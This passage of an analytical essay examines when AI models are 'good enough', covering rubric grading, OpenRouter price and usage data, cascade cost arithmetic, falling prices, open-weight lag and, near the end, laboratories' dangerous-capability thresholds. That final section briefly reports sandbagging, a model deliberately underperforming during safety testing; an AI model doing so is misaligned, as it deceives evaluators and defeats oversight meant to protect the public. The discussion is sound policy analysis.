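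Researchers have extended the idea to long reports. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) discusses DeepResearch Bench II, whose designers extract facts and inferences from survey articles written by experts. Experts revise the list, and a model must then write a report covering the same points using sources other than the original article. The report can take any form, but the facts and inferences that earn points are fixed in advance.

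A report can meet every condition on such a list and still be poor. Jing imagines a history report in which every citation is real and supports its sentence, but whose main conclusion repeats another historian's without dealing with the evidence against it. A condition about counterevidence would help with that report, but someone has to think of it first. The more original the work, the harder it is to list its merits in advance, and a lawyer who finds an argument that the rubric's writers never considered gets no points for it. A rubric also has a maximum score, so two arguments can both get full marks when one is far more likely to win.

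Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the freelance projects but gave them up. A result could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, particularly in design. Instead, they had judges assess the work as a whole and write down their reasons.

Points are also misleading when one failure can spoil everything else. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI wrote rubrics for its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average, but this doesn't mean they completed 65% of the tasks.

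A draft can have many of the right qualities and still be of very little use, as an earlier attempt at Epoch shows. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from survey data, and counted the task as done only if the result was good enough to use. After two rounds of feedback totaling about forty comments, the article was readable and had graphs and links, but it had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. A rubric would have given the draft points for the graphs and links, even though using the draft would have saved Ho no time.

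One way to handle this is to use a rubric only for the minimum and a comparison for everything above it. The Remote Labor Index does something similar when it ranks models. Judges decide which of two results comes closer to completing the project and, if both complete it, which is better overall. The company with the sales page could first reject any draft that gives the wrong price or promises something the product can't do. It could then show the remaining drafts to visitors and keep paying for new ones until the extra sales no longer cover the cost.

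## When is a stronger model not worth its price?

A stronger model is worth its price if its better results are worth more than the extra cost. The firm that updates addresses can save at most $60 per thousand updates, because only one $60 error remains. A stronger model that costs ten cents more per update would add $100 in costs, so it would lose money even if it never failed. The possible gain from a better sales page has no such limit, but if the page has few visitors, a slight improvement may earn less than the stronger model costs.

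The business scholar Clayton Christensen called this problem overshooting. In his account, market leaders keep adding power and features for their most demanding customers, who pay the most, until the product does more than ordinary customers can use. Newcomers then sell a simpler, cheaper product, which the leaders dismiss as inferior. As that product improves, it becomes good enough for most of the market, and customers start to choose by price, speed or convenience.

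A product overshoots when it reaches the flat part of a customer's value curve. The same model can overshoot one job and fall short on another. Claude Fable 5 may have been far better than anyone needed for changing an address, but it couldn't design an acceptable engagement ring.

### What developers buy

Chris Selland applied Christensen's idea to AI in *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* (Christensen Institute, November 2026). Selland's "overshoot index" uses data from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection and publishes daily token counts for the most popular ones. By late October, the index covered more than 190 trillion tokens a week.

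Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, reported results from about the first six weeks, in August and September. The method is to group models by price and add up the tokens that each group processes. The results depend on whether the grouping uses the price of input (the text a model reads) or output (the text it writes):

| Price per million tokens | Share of tokens, grouped by input price | Share of tokens, grouped by output price |
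|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | 80% | 57% |
| $1 to $5 | about 17% | about 33% |
| $5 or more | 3.3% | 10.5% |

Either way, most tokens go to models that cost much less than the leading ones. Selland considers output prices more important because most spending is on output. That may not hold for agents, which now process most of OpenRouter's tokens. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026*, 99% of the tokens agents used in October were input. An average output token costs 28 times as much as an input token the provider has stored from an earlier step, but on those figures output would still be well under half of spending on agents.

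Price is also a poor guide to capability. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that prices could differ by up to 100 times between models with similar benchmark scores, and that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than equally capable closed ones. Some of the tokens in Selland's cheapest group could therefore come from very good models. Tunguz grouped OpenRouter's tokens by model capability instead, and in August 84% of them went to models below the state of the art. The six models that produced most of those tokens delivered about 77% of the frontier's performance, at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. But the 77% figure measures general performance, so a model at that level might handle nearly all address changes correctly but almost no requests about engagement rings.

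Price cuts can also look like changes in demand. In Selland's data, one developer cut the price of a single model from $5 to $2.50 and then to $2, which moved enough tokens out of the $5-and-over group to explain its entire drop in volume. The group's share of tokens seemed to fall from 6.1% to 2.4%, and its volume fell by a third while the whole market grew by two-thirds, as would happen with overshoot. When Selland counted that model at its old price, the group's volume rose by 2%. Customers hadn't abandoned expensive models, though nearly all the growth had gone to cheaper ones.

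Selland concludes that the question is still open because the data measure the capability buyers choose, not the capability their jobs require. A manager may buy the most expensive model because that choice won't get them fired, or use a cheap one that does the job badly. Many firms also don't choose a model separately for each job. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, and that most of the others did more than 90% of their work with one model.

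The models customers choose for different kinds of work are better evidence that some jobs need less capability. In late 2025, the models that OpenRouter's customers used for programming averaged 0.51 on a general index of intelligence, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Customers used considerably weaker models for translation and role-play, although they could have used the programming models at the same prices.

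OpenRouter covers a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts it at just under 1% of the market for running language models, though it has grown enormously since and its share may have changed. Its main customers are app developers, many at young companies. Its data don't include companies that buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider, or people who subscribe to ChatGPT. A company that is happy with one laboratory's best model has little reason to use a service for switching between models, so OpenRouter's customers may care more than most about price. But Demirer and colleagues found that most use on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was also well below the frontier, and Azure's customers are probably more established.

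In late November, open-weight models processed 78% of OpenRouter's tokens, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the money. An average token from a closed model therefore cost roughly ten times as much, and customers still bought a lot of them. Not every closed model is a frontier model, but the figures are compatible with both Miessler's guess that most use doesn't need the frontier and Alexashenko's expectation that the leading laboratories can defend their margins.

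### Is 90% of the work routine?

A study by the Wharton School and the consulting firm Accenture, also from November 2026, looked at the jobs themselves. Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton-Accenture Agentic Cost Framework (WAcX)* (2026) explains that the study used O\*NET, as Mertens and colleagues did, and covered more than 18,000 tasks and work activities in 923 occupations. According to Gerut (2026), in *Most work doesn’t need the Ferrari of AI*, the researchers first considered how much human interaction and physical activity each task involves, which left 11,339 that an AI agent could do. They then scored these on five measures of complexity:

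- the number of steps that depend on one another
- any laws, regulations or audits that cover the work
- the number of computer systems involved
- any use of sensitive data
- the amount of data required

Eric Bradlow of Wharton and his co-authors judged more than 90% of the tasks routine enough for cheaper models. In each of 19 industries, only 6–11% of the work that agents could do was complex enough to typically need a frontier model. Bradlow suspects that most companies nevertheless use their most sophisticated model for everything, and McKinsey has a similar impression of business leaders.

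Neither Gerut's article nor Wharton's summary mentions any test in which models did the tasks. The 90% figure is therefore a prediction about what cheaper models can do, and it depends on where the researchers drew the line between routine and complex. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, written with Damian Saccocio, notes that when Mertens and colleagues tested models, the most capable ones produced usable work only about two-thirds of the time. This doesn't refute the 90% figure, because those models came out in 2025 or earlier and the two studies cover different sets of tasks. But it suggests that a firm shouldn't assume a cheap model will be reliable enough just because a task has a low complexity score.

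Some of the five measures reflect the consequences of a mistake more than the skill a task requires. A patient's address is no harder to update than a shopper's, though it is more sensitive and privacy law may restrict who can see it. A hospital might even prefer a weaker open-weight model for the job, because it could run the model on its own computers.

Complexity is also different from open-endedness. In life sciences, drafting copy scored low on complexity, but copy can be worth improving for a long time, especially on a sales page with a million visitors. Opening a bank account, by contrast, involves many steps, several computer systems and a lot of regulation, but once the account is correctly open, nobody would pay for a better version of it.

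The small share of complex tasks may also account for a large share of the value. Bradlow gives the example of medical research, where finding a promising mix of molecules could bring a company billions in revenue. The study found that in capital markets, technology and aerospace, the tasks companies do most often tend to be more complex. James Crowley, a co-author at Accenture, says the findings are not an argument against frontier models.

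Accenture has a commercial interest in companies worrying about AI spending. It promotes managing that spending as a discipline, and it advertises that one of its internal platforms sends each task to a suitable model at roughly one-sixth of the cost of frontier models. For a company with 100,000 employees and 35 agents, the study estimates a five-year cost ranging from about $155 million in health care to about $520 million in insurance, with computing among the largest items. Accenture's interest doesn't make the study wrong, but tests on real work by someone without a commercial interest in the results would be more convincing.

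### The cost of a completed job

A firm also needs to consider more than the price per token. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner's warning that comparing models by this price "ignores the key cost drivers of token consumption and success rates". Gartner recommends comparing the cost per successful task instead.

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. If the firm repeats failed attempts until one succeeds, it pays c/p on average for each completed task. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) uses this ratio to compare models. A made-up example shows how the model with more expensive tokens can be the cheaper one:

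| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $3 |
| Tokens per attempt | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.40 | $0.45 |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per completed task | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| Cost per completed task, with a 50-cent review of every attempt | $1.80 | $1.06 |

Review widens the gap because the firm pays for it on failed attempts too. The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a model may fail the same task every time, as the tests of computer-using agents showed, and then the firm needs a different model or a person to finish it.

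Human time often matters more than either model's price. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills*, reports a rule of thumb from Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at McKinsey. If a task takes a person an hour and checking the agent's work takes six minutes, the agent can start to create value once it succeeds more than 10% of the time. At a 10% success rate, the firm would spend an hour checking ten tasks and save an hour on the one that succeeded. The rule leaves out the cost of the model and assumes that the reviewer can recognise every failure in six minutes.

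On the same assumptions, a stronger model that succeeds 60% of the time instead of 50% saves another six minutes per task on average. If a person's time costs $50 an hour, that is worth $5, so the firm could pay several dollars more per task for the stronger model. If the task takes a person only one minute, the same improvement saves six seconds, worth about eight cents. A stronger model is therefore most likely to be worth its price when each failure leaves a person with a lot of work.

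A firm may also be able to cut costs without changing the model. Nexithon Technologies describes a study in which running the same six models with different agent software reduced the average cost per task from $0.21 to $0.12. Hämäläinen says that the choice between one agent and several can also make a large difference.

### Trying the cheap model first

A firm can use several models for the same kind of job. A router chooses a model for each request before any model has answered. A cascade, as *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes it, works in steps:

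1. A cheap model does the job, at a cost of a.
2. A check accepts or rejects the result.
3. If the check rejects it, a stronger model does the job, at a cost of b.

If the cheap model succeeds with probability s, and the check makes no mistakes, the expected cost is:

a + (1 − s)b

With a = $0.01, b = $0.20 and s = 0.9, this comes to 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = $0.03. Using the strong model for everything would cost $0.20, so the cascade saves 85%.

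The cascade costs less than the strong model as long as s is greater than a/b, which is only 5% here. But if the cheap model succeeds 30% of the time, the cascade costs 15 cents and saves only 25%. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) likewise argues that when the small model is unreliable, a cascade calls the large one so often that it saves little.

In practice, checks miss some failures. Suppose the strong model gets 99% of all jobs right and its errors are all on jobs that the cheap model also fails. It then succeeds on 90% of the jobs that the cheap model gets wrong. If the firm accepts the strong model's answers without another check, the results are:

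| Share of the cheap model's failures that the check catches | Model cost per job | Jobs done wrong | Total cost per job if an error costs $0.60 | Total cost per job if an error costs $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.030 | 1.0% | $0.04 | $0.63 |
| 90% | $0.028 | 1.9% | $0.04 | $1.17 |
| 50% | $0.020 | 5.5% | $0.05 | $3.32 |
| No check (cheap model alone) | $0.010 | 10.0% | $0.07 | $6.01 |
| Strong model alone | $0.200 | 1.0% | $0.21 | $0.80 |

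A worse check lowers the model bill because it sends fewer jobs to the strong model. A firm that looked only at this bill would think a bad check was saving it money. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) similarly warns that if a check accepts most answers but can't tell good ones from bad, quality differs even though the cost figures look the same.

When an error costs $60, the check has to catch about 97% of the cheap model's failures for the cascade to beat the strong model. At 60 cents per error, the cheap model is the better choice even without a check.

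A check can also reject good results. If it rejected 20% of the cheap model's successes, the firm would pay for the strong model on another 18% of jobs, and the average cost per job would rise from three cents to 6.6 cents. If a person also has to spend 50 cents' worth of time checking each result, the 17-cent saving disappears.

Cascades therefore suit tasks with a cheap and accurate check, such as writing code that has thorough tests or processing invoices whose totals a program can add up. Taking a patient's history is a poor fit because the notes don't show what was left out.

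### What researchers have saved

Many tasks have no ready-made check, so researchers train one. FrugalGPT, a cascade from 2023, used a small language model to score each answer and accepted those that passed a threshold. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* reports that FrugalGPT reduced costs by up to 98% and that a later system, AutoMix, saved more than 50%.

More recent savings can be much smaller. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a model will answer a maths problem correctly, based on the model's internal activity before it writes anything. When the system sent problems with an estimated chance of success below 60% to a stronger model, it matched the 91.2% accuracy of one of the stronger models at 17% lower cost. The possible saving depends on how far apart the models' prices are and how often the cheap one succeeds, so the range from 17% to 98% can't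 be used to rank the methods.

*Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) combines a router with a cascade. It sorts similar questions into groups and assigns a model to each group. If that model is cheap, a classifier then uses the question and answer to decide whether to pass the question to the strongest model in use. The researchers trained the classifier on questions with known answers, which a firm may not have for its own work. They also count the time spent on a rejected answer, since the user has to wait for two models instead of one. The delay could matter in a live customer chat, but probably not for address changes that run overnight.

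In *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), the gain from a cascade depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, for the stronger models as well as the cheap one. The stronger models matter because sending a question to one that would also get it wrong costs another 20 cents and doesn't help.

Cascades have a different problem on open-ended tasks, because the check would have to estimate how much better the strong model's answer would be before that answer exists. A cheap model's legal argument could pass every check for real citations and correct procedure, even though the client might have benefited from the strong model's version. It is simpler to choose the model by what is at stake. For example, a company could use the strong model for a page with a million visitors and the cheap one for a page with ten thousand.

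Setting up a cascade also costs money. Thompson gives the example of a computer-vision system that checks for spoiled ingredients. It costs about the same to build for a large bread factory as for a corner bakery, but only the factory makes enough bread to justify it. If a firm spends $5,000 on building and testing a cascade that saves 17 cents per job, it needs about 29,000 jobs to break even. A firm with a few hundred address changes a year should probably pick one model that is reliable enough.

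To find that model, the firm could use a test that Selland proposes for the whole market. It would run real business tasks, such as extracting fields from documents, on every model from the most expensive to the cheapest, then choose the cheapest one that meets a threshold published before the results are in. Otherwise it would be tempting to set the threshold wherever the preferred model passes. A more expensive model may not perform better. In the invoice test, the mid-tier configuration resolved more cases than the premium one. No single threshold would settle the choice for the sales page, so the company would have to estimate how many more visitors would buy with each more expensive model.

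## Does a model that is good enough today stay good enough?

Suppose the firm has chosen the cheapest model that updates addresses reliably enough, and a month later a lab releases a better one. The old model still gets the same share of records right, because a trained model doesn't wear out, and customers still want their parcels to arrive. But the firm may find new work for its models, its rivals may upgrade, and the same reliability may become much cheaper.

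### The airliner argument

In July 2026, Raffel compared language models to airliners, using a story from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. Airliners had been getting faster and bigger for years before Boeing developed the 747 in the mid-1960s, when its main project was a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. Halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the extra cost, inconvenience and noise.

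Raffel suspects that language models might go the same way, for three reasons:

1. Making models better by making them bigger costs exponentially more. Raffel cites an estimate that training costs grow about fivefold a year.
2. Where models are already quite helpful, better ones may add little. Nobody needs a model that can settle research problems in mathematics to get a taco recipe.
3. Smaller models keep catching up. The computation needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, which means it falls by almost two-thirds in a year.

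Raffel therefore suggests that developers put their effort into shrinking models that are already good enough.

The first premise matters only if the value of better models grows more slowly than their cost, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Raffel supports the second premise mainly with an anecdote. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable to fix a simple bug in an app's interface, and the model built a framework for running the app and taking screenshots before changing two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and that the stronger model mostly allowed its user to be lazy. But somebody would have had to set up those tools, and saving people work is a large part of why firms pay for models.

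Airliners also differ from models in that a faster plane makes the same trip sooner, while a better model may do a job that no earlier model could.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued the opposite in the same month. He said that people have been calling models good enough since GPT-4 came out in 2023, and that they have been wrong. This is a good reason to distrust predictions that users will soon stop wanting better models, but it is a weaker argument about any particular task. GPT-4 was probably good enough to reword a polite email in 2023, and it probably still is.

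### How both can be right

People who no longer have to do one task often move on to a harder one. After automating its address changes, the firm may want a model to handle complaints, and the model that was reliable with addresses may be bad at those. In Fast Company Middle East's *The era of 'good enough' AI has arrived*, the newsletter writer Azeem Azhar says that you don't need a Nobel scientist's intelligence to appeal a parking ticket, but he expects cheap models to create habits that eventually lead people to want what "only the frontier can satisfy".

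Spending can therefore rise even as prices fall. In an example from *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026), the price of a unit of AI work drops from $1 to $0.10, but a job that used to take one unit now takes 50 because an agent plans, uses tools and checks its own work. The bill for that job rises from $1 to $5. After 5,000 engineers started using a coding agent, Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months.

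Users can also raise their standard for the same task, much as Simon's satisficers do when good options are easy to find. Max Weinbach, an analyst quoted in the same Fast Company article, says that people who settle for an adequate version of a tool they use every day often regret it. For example, Weinbach says almost everyone would pay $20 a month to nearly guarantee a correct answer the first time rather than run a nearly free model six times. These users want more reliability rather than a better answer. Customers can also come to expect faster service, such as an address change within a minute instead of overnight.

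When a task's payoff depends on how well rivals do, a rival's upgrade can make an unchanged result worth less. A lawyer whose opponent has bought a better model, for example, has a reason to upgrade. Watkins argues that older AI capabilities stop giving any firm an advantage because every competitor can buy them. Watkins expects tools that draft doctors' notes and assign billing codes, for instance, to improve a hospital's margins but not its competitive position. But the notes don't get worse when another hospital buys the same tool, so a hospital that only wants good notes has no reason to upgrade.

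Some jobs only have to be done once, so a team may need a stronger model only briefly. For example, a software team might put off moving its program to a new version of its framework, and try each new model on the migration until one succeeds. After that, the team's remaining work may be easy enough for a cheaper model.

### How quickly a solved task becomes cheap

Researchers measure the price of a fixed level of performance differently, and their estimates of how fast it falls vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead counted all the tokens a model used to complete a benchmark, which matters because newer models often write much more before they answer. They found that, among models with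 the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses OpenRouter prices and usage up to October 2026 to estimate that the price per token falls 71% a year for models with the same capability, speed and other features. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the lowest price for a model of roughly GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold in 45 months, an average of threefold a year.

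| Estimate | What stays the same | What $100 of use would cost a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Score on one benchmark, priced per token | $0.11 to $11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark, priced per full run | $10 to $20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | General capability and features, priced per token | $29 |
| Mozilla | Roughly GPT-4's quality, priced per token | $34 |

Alexashenko's prediction that today's work will soon cost a tenth as much is therefore reasonable if "soon" means one to two years. At Zhang and colleagues' rate it would take about 22 months. (Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds slower declines, with prices halving every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. But the models in each class also improve, so those figures don't show the price of a fixed capability.)

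Prices fall fastest for performance that models have only recently reached. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. So a job that only the best models can do today may quickly become cheap, while one that weak models have done for years may not get much cheaper.

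A firm that keeps the same model usually won't see these savings. Zhang and colleagues found that developers rarely change a model's price after release, and that when the price of a widely used model does change, it rises about as often as it falls. Nearly all of the decline comes from new models that offer more for the same money. Open-weight models can also get more expensive. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output price 2.3- to 4.6-fold, which Mozilla calls the first such increase for an open model.

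The firm has to switch models to get the lower price, and switching also costs money. If a model costs 5 cents per address change and an equally good one costs 71% less a year later, switching would save 3.55 cents per change. At 10,000 changes a year, the firm would save $355, which might not cover the cost of testing the new model. At a million changes, it would save $35,500 and should probably switch.

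Customers as a group have saved only part of what falling prices would have allowed. On OpenRouter, the average price paid per token fell 17% a year, while the price of a fixed capability fell 71%. Some customers kept using old models at their old prices, but most spending moved to newer models, so customers must have used much of the difference to buy more capable or faster ones. This supports Ball's side of the argument, but it doesn't show that customers wanted better results on their old tasks, because the platform has grown enormously and much of the work on it is new.

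Always buying the newest model has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning before answering.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Once an open-weight model can do a job, any company with the right hardware can offer the model, which limits what the leading laboratories can charge. The lag between the best closed and open models is therefore a rough guide to how long a new ability stays expensive.

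Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open model on a general index. Epoch AI has made a similar comparison with its own index, and its *Open-weight models* lists results for particular skills. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their test data private.

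| What the study measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General index, Amazon Ergo, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
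| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the best open-weight model overall, and Amazon Ergo is the best American one. The lag depends on the date of the comparison because it grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4.

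Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A closed laboratory makes an advance, such as models that reason at length or work as agents, and others then learn to copy it. By their measure, open models have taken about half as long to catch up each time. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning period, and in the current period Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But there have been only three periods, and the result depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it.

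A firm can't tell from any of these lags when an open model will be able to do the firm's work. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around Fable and partly to the benchmarks, since developers can train a model on tasks similar to the public ones. The best open models also aren't always very cheap. According to Mozilla, the leading open model at the start of September cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on a general index.

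### Are open and closed models growing apart?

Nathan Lambert argues in the newsletter Interconnects that open and closed models are on "different exponentials", with separate markets that will both grow quickly. Lambert thinks people who depend on coding agents will always pay for the best one because they can see that they get more done with it, and would pay $2,000 a month for one. Closed laboratories can also design the model, its tools and the system that runs it to work together, while open models have to work in many different settings. Lambert expects closed laboratories to compete on speed or energy use if more intelligence ever stops being useful.

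In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert writes that many businesses would like to switch to open models but find them not good enough at "out-of-distribution" tasks, meaning tasks unlike those the models were trained on. For example, an open model might handle a standard address change but fail when the request arrives as a photograph of a handwritten form in an unusual layout. Lambert predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automation, and expects their developers to eventually stop chasing the leading models' general scores and concentrate on cheap models for narrow jobs.

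Lambert has worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, so his criticism of them doesn't come from a competitor. The longer lag on private benchmarks also fits the view that open models do worse on unfamiliar problems, although the private tests may cover different skills. There is less evidence that the two kinds of model are moving apart in capability, since the general indexes show a lag of a few months that shrinks and grows with each release. Lambert's argument is more convincing as a forecast that some customers will pay for the best available model while others look for one that meets a fixed threshold.

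Lambert says that companies of the second kind tend to find a model that is good enough for a task and never replace it, because setting it up was expensive. If that is common, companies should keep using old models for much of the same work long after better ones come out.

### Do users keep their old models?

On OpenRouter, old models lose market share quickly. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 models that were among the most capable at release. A typical model had lost half its revenue share 12 weeks after its launch period, and only about 4% of that share was left after a year. Newer models from other companies took roughly four-fifths of what it lost.

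A model's share can fall without customers leaving. Revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year, and the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned 8% less than at the start, or 39% less under a different definition of a leading model. Much of the old work may have stayed where it was while new work went to new models. But Zhang and colleagues found that models lose share within individual applications, so those applications were giving newer models a growing part of their work. We can't tell from token counts whether any particular job moved.

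The rate of decline also depends on the kind of work. A leading model's share of programming tokens halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play tokens in seven months, while its share of translation tokens doesn't decline. This fits the idea that programmers keep finding harder work for better models, while many translations are finished once the meaning is clear. Role-play fits less well, because users are slow to leave even though a story can always be better. They may like a particular model's style, or care more about price. How fast users switch is therefore not a reliable test of whether a task is open-ended.

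*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, tracked users instead of revenue. It grouped each model's users by the month they started and counted how many were still active later. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later. Users who started in later months left sooner. Some people who had stopped using DeepSeek's models came back after a month or more.

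Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the loyal users had a problem no earlier model could solve, built their systems around the first one that could, and then had little reason to change. That would be good evidence for Lambert's view, but the data can't confirm it. The researchers couldn't see users' prompts or the models' answers, so they couldn't tell whether a problem had been solved. They also counted users as retained in any month they returned, even if most of their work had gone elsewhere. A user who left might have found a better model, signed a contract directly with a laboratory, or finished a one-off job like the software migration.

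Old models can also stay widely used without being the best at anything. Tunguz notes that in July 2026, GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model about a year old, still processed 36% as many tokens per day on OpenRouter as Claude Opus 4.8.

Zhang and colleagues expect large companies, which are missing from OpenRouter's data, to switch models more slowly than the customers in it, because these companies have tested a model within their own systems. They expect chatbot users, who are also missing, to switch at least as fast as those customers, because the developer usually changes the default model for them.

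Even a firm that is happy with its model may not be able to keep it. Developers in Zhang and colleagues' data typically announced a model's retirement after 11 months and stopped running it after 16. If the firm updates its addresses with a closed model, it will have to test a replacement every year or so. It can keep an open-weight model for as long as it has the hardware to run it.

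## What does the distinction mean for thresholds on dangerous capabilities?

A firm that updates addresses wants to know whether a model is good enough to use. The laboratory that made the model must also find out whether it is good enough to help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. If it is, the laboratory needs stronger safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* uses the term "capability thresholds" for the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are needed.

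In tests for dangerous capabilities, underrating a model is the more serious mistake. A firm that underrates a model misses some savings, but a laboratory that does so may release the model without the safeguards it needs. A model might also do worse on purpose during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists two possible responses: find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

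A low success rate can also matter more for a dangerous capability than for a routine task. A model that got 5% of address changes right would be useless. But if someone looking for a flaw in a program can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked, a 5% chance per attempt becomes a 95% chance over 59 independent attempts. The laboratory should then look at pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, instead of the success rate of a single attempt. A 5% chance is much less useful to an attacker when each attempt takes months and expensive materials.

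### How the laboratories word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in trusted positions that could carry out sabotage, and one concerns automated research. None of the four is about cyberattacks. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Here are seven of the two companies' thresholds, in shortened form:

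| Threshold | What the model can do | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | Not specified |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 |
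| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or attack such targets in new ways given only a general goal | Well-protected systems |
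| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | The fastest pace before AI contributed much |

The baseline years in the last column affect which models cross the threshold. With 2021 as the baseline, every model that gives novices dangerous help crosses it, even if other models already give the same help. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the tools available at the time, only the first such model would cross the threshold, because a second one giving the same help would add nothing.

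Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels as the points at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind (2025) says it has sharpened these definitions to pick out the threats that need the strictest governance, and that it applies some protections before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 it added a second kind of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

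Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. At OpenAI, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the February 2026 rewrite that introduced this approach, says that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep. But it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

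Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A laboratory can write down a threshold clearly and still lack a reliable way to check it, as with a completion criterion.

### Harms that need a fixed level of help

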